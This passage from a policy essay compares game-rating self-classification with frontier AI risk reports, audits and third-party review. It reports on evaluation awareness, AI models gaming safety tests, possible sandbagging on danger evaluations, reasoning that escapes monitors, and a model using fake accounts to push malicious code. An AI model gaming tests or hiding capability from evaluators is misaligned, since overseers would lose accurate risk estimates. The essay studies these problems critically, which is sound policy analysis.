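Epoch wasn't a perfectly independent judge either. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, and Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about this. Epoch also discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the questions. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them, and Epoch did publish a result that embarrassed OpenAI.

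The generous setting would have been the right one for a danger test, because a safety team wants to know the most that a determined user could get out of the model, while a customer wants to know what the product does at its normal price. A company that ran its weapons tests with ordinary settings and reported the equivalent of the 10% would understate the danger, even if every number it published were accurate.

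### Twice as fast, or nearly

Anthropic treats a sustained doubling of its research pace as a sign that AI has crossed a threshold that matters for safety. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had less than doubled that pace, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

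The public statement is consistent with that number, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If the estimate could be off by even 10% either way, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2, and "roughly two" would have been a more informative summary. Anthropic did say publicly that it was less confident than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

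Rounding matters here because a small difference can move a model across a threshold into a different category. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't easily judge how accurate these reports are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up its competitors, which is a believable reason and, for a company worried about an AI race, arguably a responsible one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redacted evidence in general terms. It added that much of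 this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### What outside reviewers found

Similarly, in each of its earlier reviews, METR broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but had doubts about how Anthropic reached it.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | Did METR agree about the risk? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Yes | Several supporting claims were weak |
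| May 2026, on AI automating research | Very low | Yes, but because of later evidence | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| November 2026, on AI automating research | Low | Yes | The models may have crossed a threshold |

The May review is the most critical. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It came to agree because, after the model's release, METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and no public reports had appeared of it doing so.

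Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for example, one answer shifts the result by five percentage points. Even if all 20 had said that the model couldn't replace a researcher, as many as 14% of the wider staff might think it could, because a random sample of 20 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 5%).

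In its March review, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low, but worried that Anthropic's tests might be unreliable if the model detected that it was being tested. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. It was more confident that the risk was low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

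These reviews are good evidence about three of Anthropic's reports but don't show much about the rest of the industry. All five reviews of company risk reports that METR lists between October 2025 and November 2026 are of Anthropic's. METR has also reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing one set of models and tested other companies' systems. But a company that invites criticism of its full argument is probably more careful than one that doesn't. A ratings board that checked only developers who volunteered would have the same problem.

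If a company can block a review of its own report, the public may see only the reviews that went fairly well. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. For the November review, METR had at least secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important.

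### Facts the company didn't know

Anthropic has also had to correct itself. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts to find these cases. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a batch that the search had missed and that contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

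The July report looks like an honest oversight, since a company that wanted to hide an incident would probably not have announced it and widened the search 3,400-fold. The fourth incident came to light partly because an outsider was about to look at the files, which is some evidence that companies are more thorough when they expect a check.

The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR didn't know about it in March, when it took some reassurance from that model's clean record in public use. The incident happened in a test, so it wasn't part of that record, but how reassuring a clean record is still depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents.

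After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Even if Anthropic was right about its models' capabilities during those months, it could have been wrong about the risk, which also depended on a safeguard that wasn't fully working.

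### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A company can also choose a cautious category and then face a dispute about what that category requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold and was treating it as High risk as a precaution.

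The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

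OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards apply only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to act independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

The two sides therefore agreed on the category but disagreed about whether High cybersecurity risk alone required the safeguards or the model also had to be capable of long independent work. OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that can't do much alone has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI wrote the rule, then explained what it meant in the same report that announced a product the rule might have held back. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and SB 53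 is so new that nobody knows how a court would treat an ambiguous framework.

California doesn't seem to have announced any finding by early December, so the complaint remains an allegation. But it shows a weakness in making promises enforceable. It is harder to catch a company breaking a vague framework than a precise one, so the law may reward companies that write vague ones.

### What happened when novices tried

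Companies usually give their models high biology ratings because of test scores, without knowing whether the models help people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet without AI.

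Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that modelled how someone might produce a virus. The researchers used a harmless stand-in, gave participants no instruction beyond safety and AI training, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

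AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. When the task was to keep cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

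In a companion survey, biologists and skilled forecasters had expected a much bigger effect, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete the core sequence. AI models do very well on written biology tests, but these scores may overstate how much the models help beginners. One possible reason, Hong and colleagues suggest, is that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

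### Did companies over-rate their models?

Some of the models in the trial, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had precautionary ratings. The trial suggests that the models' effect on beginners was modest, so those ratings may have been too high.

It can't establish that, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with this completion rate would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Suppose a company had thought there was a 30% chance that its model doubled those odds, and otherwise had no effect. A doubling would still produce a non-significant result 64% of the time, and no effect would do so about 95% of the time. The company should then lower its estimate to

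(0.3 × 0.64) ÷ (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 22%.

This estimate uses only the fact that the result wasn't significant. The AI group did slightly worse, which would lower the estimate a little more. But the chance of danger would still be far above the 1% that justified safeguards in the earlier example, so the company should keep them.

A rating that overstates a model's risk can still lead to the right decision, provided the company says it is being cautious and lowers the rating when it gets better evidence.

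The trial is also limited in scope. Its participants resemble the novices in OpenAI's High threshold more than the people with basic technical training in Anthropic's lower threshold, and it provides no evidence about experts. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the project harder. The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

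The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and had a seat on the trial's advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before they started, so it would have been hard to skew the result to look reassuring.

### When the model knows it is a test

All these checks depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in normal use, and that assumption is getting weaker. In one alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported the figure and added that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had written in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

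Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internals, and counted only the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the earlier shares as 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and the broader figure could both be right, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then act as it would have anyway.

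An honest developer can misreport because of this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, the developer will measure

0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 0.7%.

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real uses, the true rate in the world is

0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 5% ≈ 4.6%.

The developer would report less than a sixth of the real rate, even though every number in the report accurately recorded the test results. Running more tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the 0.7% without bringing it closer to the real rate.

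The developer could look separately at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. But 1,000 test runs would include only about 40 of these, with perhaps two instances of misbehaviour. Those 40 runs would also be unusual, because something about them had failed to arouse the model's suspicion.

These misbehaviour rates are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller or even zero. Critics complain mainly that Anthropic hasn't measured it. Cheema points out that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because 43% could be harmless or alarming depending on the size and direction of that change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does acknowledge as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

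The same problem can affect tests of dangerous skills. A model that recognised such a test might perform below its ability, and the developer would then put it in too low a risk category.

Developers have relied partly on reading a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects it is being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, then its failure to mention a test is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

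XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which had acted very aggressively in a test, but disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or had recognised the tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test awareness also rose in Chinese models, from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months.

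### Two audiences

A game developer whose game has a loot box mostly wants a lower rating. A frontier company has conflicting incentives, because it wants customers and investors to believe that its model is very capable and regulators to believe that it isn't very dangerous.

These pressures can cancel out when both audiences read the same claim. Economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a public statement to two audiences can be believable even when the speaker would have misled either one in private. If each extra point a company reports on a cybersecurity test earns it $3 million in sales but also costs it $3 million in additional safeguards, the company gains nothing by overstating or understating its score.

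Commercial pressure to claim a high score comes closest to offsetting a developer's wish for a low risk rating in cybersecurity, because finding weaknesses in software is both a valuable service and a dangerous skill. Anthropic advertised Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released, in the same document that set out the model's risks. This pressure is weaker in biology, because most customers care much less about a model's skill in virology.

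The balance also fails when a company can tell different audiences different things. It can announce a maths score from a version with unlimited computing power and run its danger tests on one with less. It can also describe the same finding in two ways. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

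Altman may just have been shortening a complicated point for social media. But his version was also better advertising, because a model too dangerous to release without special safeguards sounds impressive. A company that gives its model a high risk rating is therefore not always acting against its own interest. The rating hurts the company when it leads to expensive safeguards or a delayed release, but much less when it mainly brings publicity.

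## Which lessons from game ratings carry over to AI, and what checks would help?

Random checks are the most useful practice AI regulators could copy from game ratings. Self-classification is riskier for AI in most respects, because the danger is harder to see and a mistake can be harder to undo. But there are so few frontier developers that outsiders could check every major model, which no ratings board could do for games. Two large field experiments also suggest which checks work. One found that people file more honest tax returns when someone else reports the same facts, and the other found that auditors report factory pollution more honestly when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them.

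### How far the comparison goes

Anyone can check a game's content by playing it, but an AI system's risk often depends on who uses it. Some recruiters, for example, rely on *Siftwell*'s scores more than others do. A model can also become more capable after release if someone gives it more computing power or better supporting software. This makes self-classification riskier for AI, because an honest developer can misclassify a system and an outsider may not be able to tell.

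The difference is smaller for some legal tiers. For example, it is easy to check whether *Siftwell* scores applicants. Regulators could therefore copy IARC's division of labour. The provider would answer concrete questions, such as whether the system scores people or changes the order in which a recruiter sees them, and the regulator's formula would apply the legal test. Canada already does something like this for its own departments. This wouldn't settle the hard cases, where a decision tree seemed to make people in Hanif and colleagues' experiment disagree more. But the provider could no longer interpret the law in its own favour, and a false answer to a plain question is much easier to prove than a bad legal argument.

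Frontier companies have even more freedom because they write their own thresholds, as if each game developer drew up its own criteria for a PEGI 16 rating. This also makes self-classification riskier, but it would be fairly simple to have a regulator or standards body write the thresholds instead.

Mistakes are also harder to correct with AI. A store can change a game's rating in minutes, and with *San Andreas*, shops could relabel or return the discs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters or withdraw the model, although this comes too late for anyone already harmed. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. They can't recall those copies, and users can retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

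Rating first and checking later, as IARC does, is a reasonable approach for many hosted AI systems but a bad one for powerful open models, which need a check before release. Suppose an official discovers after three months that a developer put a dangerous model in too low a category. If the developer hosts the model, it can stop most of the harm that day. If it has published the weights, correcting the category does little more than warn people.

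The one big difference in AI's favour is that there are fewer developers to check. IARC serves more than 3 million developers, whereas METR found only 12 companies with frontier safety policies. If each released four major models a year, outsiders would have 48 to review, fewer than the 84 IARC ratings the Australian Classification Board checked in 2024–25.

Reviewing a model takes much more work than playing a game. METR's tests of Opus 5.5 took 10 business days and covered only research abilities. At that pace, 48 reviews would take 480 working days, or about a year for two teams, and would cover only one kind of danger. An industry that spends billions on training models can afford that much skilled work.

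Systems like *Siftwell* fall somewhere in between, so authorities could check a much larger share of them than the 1.2% of games that Australia checks.

### When someone else reports the same facts

In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's income directly to the tax authority, and taxpayers declare the rest themselves. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. They randomly chose half for a thorough, unannounced audit of their 2007 tax returns and left the other half unaudited. The next year, randomly chosen people from both groups learned in advance that they had either a 50% or a 100% chance of an audit.

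People evaded tax on 0.2% to 0.9% of income that a third party also reported, depending on the type of income, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, which summarises an earlier version of the study. They evaded tax on roughly 37% of income that only the taxpayer reported.

Self-reported income was only about 5% of all income, but it accounted for 87% of the evasion auditors detected. Evasion on 37% of that 5% comes to about 1.9% of all income, while evasion on 0.3% of the other 95% would add only about 0.3%.

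People weren't randomly assigned to jobs with or without an employer to report their pay, so the self-employed may be more willing to cheat or may find their taxes more confusing. But such differences would have to be enormous to explain a gap of at least 40 to 1. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes pay what they owe mainly because they have little opportunity to cheat.

The audits and warnings were assigned at random, so the evidence about their effects is stronger. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year, and so did people who had only received a warning. An AI authority could copy the warning at little expense by telling providers that it will audit a certain share of exemptions next year, but providers would stop believing this if the audits never happened.

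A third party that can do what the employer or the bank does is harder to find. A company that rents out computers could report how much computing a customer used for training, which would confirm whether a model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Siftwell*'s customers know how much weight they give its scores. But no outsider routinely knows whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so third-party reporting would be much less useful for checking capability thresholds.

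The third party also has to be independent. A Danish employer has good reason to report wages in full because it can deduct them from its taxable profit. But an employer that uses *Siftwell* has its own duties if the system is high-risk, so it also benefits from the lower tier, and its report might be as slanted as the provider's.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Outside auditors don't help much if they depend on the company they are checking. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

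Under the rules, audit teams needed scientific qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor around 40,000. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

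The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-check readings earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

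Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of airborne dust readings were over the legal limit, but repeat measurements at the same plants put 59% over it. The auditors had reported most plants as just under the limit, where they would look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
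| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

*"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.*

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors.

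Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement that depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the drop in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The state regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. An audit of a frontier model would have the same weakness if the company faced no consequences when the audit found it had chosen too low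 a risk category.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

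Applying the result to AI raises bigger problems. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same equipment can expect similar numbers, but three qualified chemists gave Mythos 5.1 very different ratings. Paying AI auditors to agree with a second team could therefore teach them to guess what that team will say. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms available in the first year, far more than the groups that can test a frontier model properly. Its auditors were often making numbers up, and a reform that removes the temptation might gain less in AI, where nobody has shown that evaluators do this.

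The method works better for legal tiers, because many people could learn to check whether a hiring tool scores applicants, and two of them should usually agree.

### A register that outsiders can use

A public register of exempted systems lets outsiders question providers' claims. The EU could make its register more useful by restoring the short summary of reasons for each exemption, which it dropped.

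The Danish results suggest adding a second source of facts. For example, an authority could ask randomly chosen customers of a registered system how they use it. If *Siftwell Basic*'s provider says that its search box only organises information, but 40 of 50 recruiters say they never look beyond the first page of results, the authority has good reason to look more closely. An honest provider may also learn something new from the answers. Recruiters would be more likely to answer frankly if the authority promised not to use their answers against them.

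The register can't help officials find providers that deny having a listed use at all. Officials would have to search the market for them, for instance by taking a random sample of products that companies advertise to recruiters and looking each one up in the register.

### How many exemptions to audit

An authority doesn't need to audit thousands of systems to learn whether exemptions are usually right. Suppose it draws 300 exempted systems at random, examines each one, and finds no errors. If 1% of all exemptions were wrong, the chance of such a clean result would be

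0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If an authority checks a random sample of 300 systems and finds no misclassifications, it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. When a check finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of systems checked.

| Random audits with no errors found | True error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
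| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The result would be nearly the same whether the register had 5,000 entries or 500,000. If each took two days, 300 audits would occupy about three officials for a year.

A sample of 300 exemptions would also be useful if many turned out to be wrong. If officials found 57 errors, the rate would be 19%, the same as in the Australian game audit, with a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way. They could then see which of the four exemption conditions caused most of the errors and rewrite the guidance.

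The calculation assumes that officials recognise every wrong exemption they check. If they miss half, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. The sample must also be random, and the authority should publish its results separately from those of targeted checks, which the Australian Board didn't do.

Sampling is much less useful for frontier models. Even if reviewers examined all 48 of a year's major models and agreed with every classification, that record would be consistent with an underlying error rate of up to 6%. That rate might be tolerable for a hiring tool, but not for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A good record in past years therefore does not justify skipping the review of the next model.

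### Fines and advance answers

A flat maximum fine, such as California's, soon becomes trivial to a large company, while a maximum set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, increases as the company grows.

Fines and random audits work best together. If an authority audits 5% of exempted systems each year, a system that stays on sale for five years has a 23% chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.95⁵). In the earlier example, where misclassifying *Siftwell* would save €200,000, it would take a 6.3% chance of detection to deter a provider with a turnover of €100 million, and a 25% chance to deter one with €20 million. Auditing 5% a year would therefore deter the larger company but fall just short of deterring the smaller one.

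This assumes that the audit exposes the misclassification and that the authority imposes the maximum fine. The AI Act's protection for honest mistakes is worth keeping, because without it cautious providers would put harmless systems in the high-risk tier. But the EU could limit it to providers that wrote a serious assessment before launch, which would give providers a reason to write one.

Honest providers would gain more from being able to ask in advance, as companies in South Korea can, although some won't realise that they need to.

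Publishing the answers without naming the companies that asked would also help companies that never ask. If the developer of *Siftwell Basic* were told that its search box was exempt, other companies could read the reasons and compare their own products. A confirmation should hold only while the facts behind it stay the same, so that a company can't get approval for a search box and then add a score the following month. With these limits, advance confirmation seems well worth offering, although it will catch very few companies that are trying to cheat.

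### Who should audit frontier models?

Most of the recent American proposals for frontier models involve outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the general case for them, arguing that independent experts should get deep, secure access to companies' private information, verify the companies' safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Financial auditors already do something similar with company accounts.

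*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, supports letting companies design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims, because officials can learn about the risks before deciding on stricter rules. But the report says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models so that it can verify those claims.

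Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has passed a law to set standards for auditors and another to register them, and Virginia is studying whether to license them. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these bills.

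A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of the largest companies' models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards are in place.

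An annual audit can examine how a company makes its decisions, but it can't catch every wrong decision before release. Anthropic released three major models between 1 September and 9 November 2026, so an audit that December would have come after all three releases.

A plan from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, comes closer to what ratings boards do for boxed games. In July he proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry regulates its own brokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

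The game rating systems ESRB and PEGI show that rival companies can accept common standards. But some of PEGI's partners have lost developers to Steam, which has fewer rules. A standards body that AI companies could leave freely would face the same pressure, so membership, or at least the review, would have to be compulsory.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. They could follow a model through training instead of waiting for the finished version. Critics interviewed for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* see several problems with this, most of which also apply to other kinds of audit.

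### Cost, delay and scarce experts

The Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. Those figures don't apply to AI, but checking exemptions would also be fairly cheap. For frontier models, delay matters more than fees. Anthropic's first two autumn releases were three weeks apart, and a 10-day review that began when each model was finished would have taken up most of the time between them.

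Giving reviewers access during training would shorten the wait. They could also save the full review for models that are clearly more capable than the last one they fully reviewed. Comparing each new model with that one, rather than just with the previous release, would stop small improvements from adding up unnoticed.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. People with those skills can easily find work at the companies they would be auditing. By the time *Trust but Verify* came out, for example, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the California office that receives companies' reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

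California's new register could make the shortage worse, because it bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Keeping out incompetent auditors is sensible, but a broad definition of an audit could also discourage research by unlicensed academics and students, who produced much of the best evidence on loot boxes and hiring tools.

More auditors wouldn't solve everything, because the tests are often poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know. This is a reason to fund better tests and to be modest about what an audit proves. Leaving assessment to developers wouldn't avoid the problem, because they have to use the same imperfect tests.

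### Secrets and divided loyalties

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A full report on a model's weapons tests could help someone build a weapon, and details of its training could help a competitor. Amodei would let Anthropic redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving this right defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

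A company could justify redacting almost anything from an audit report by calling it "proprietary." A workable compromise would let the company propose redactions and have someone else decide whether to allow them. The regulator would see the whole report, and the auditor could tell the public whether the missing parts affect the conclusion. Anthropic has already accepted part of this arrangement by agreeing that METR can disclose whether the company redacted anything important.

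Auditors also need more than access to documents. Chiodo says that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they mainly need to talk to staff. But auditors who spend months among the staff may become their friends. Edwards calls the embedded arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving evaluators between companies would help, but each new team would have to learn an unfamiliar system. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation does little while the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

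The model may also behave differently with an auditor. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who uses the company's own accounts might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo would therefore sample a model's behaviour when it has no cue that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Auditors would need both tests before release and samples of real use, since each would miss different things.

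Money is the most familiar source of bias. The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron fraud came out, as proof that a single scandal can destroy an auditor. But the need to protect its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's books. Under the White House agreement, the companies hire their own auditors, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

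The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system much closer to the reformed system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, charge the industry fees to pay for audits, and assign an auditor to each job. The steady income might also attract new audit firms and ease the shortage of experts.

The fee system would be opt-in, though, and companies with serious problems to hide would have the least reason to join. Neutral assignment also wouldn't help if the auditor had to answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect companies more than the public, and cites New York City's hiring law as an audit rule too narrow to change much. An employer there can publish a favourable audit of bias in its hiring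 tool even if the tool is useless at finding good employees. A frontier company could likewise pass an audit of whether it followed its own framework, even if the problem was the framework's thresholds.
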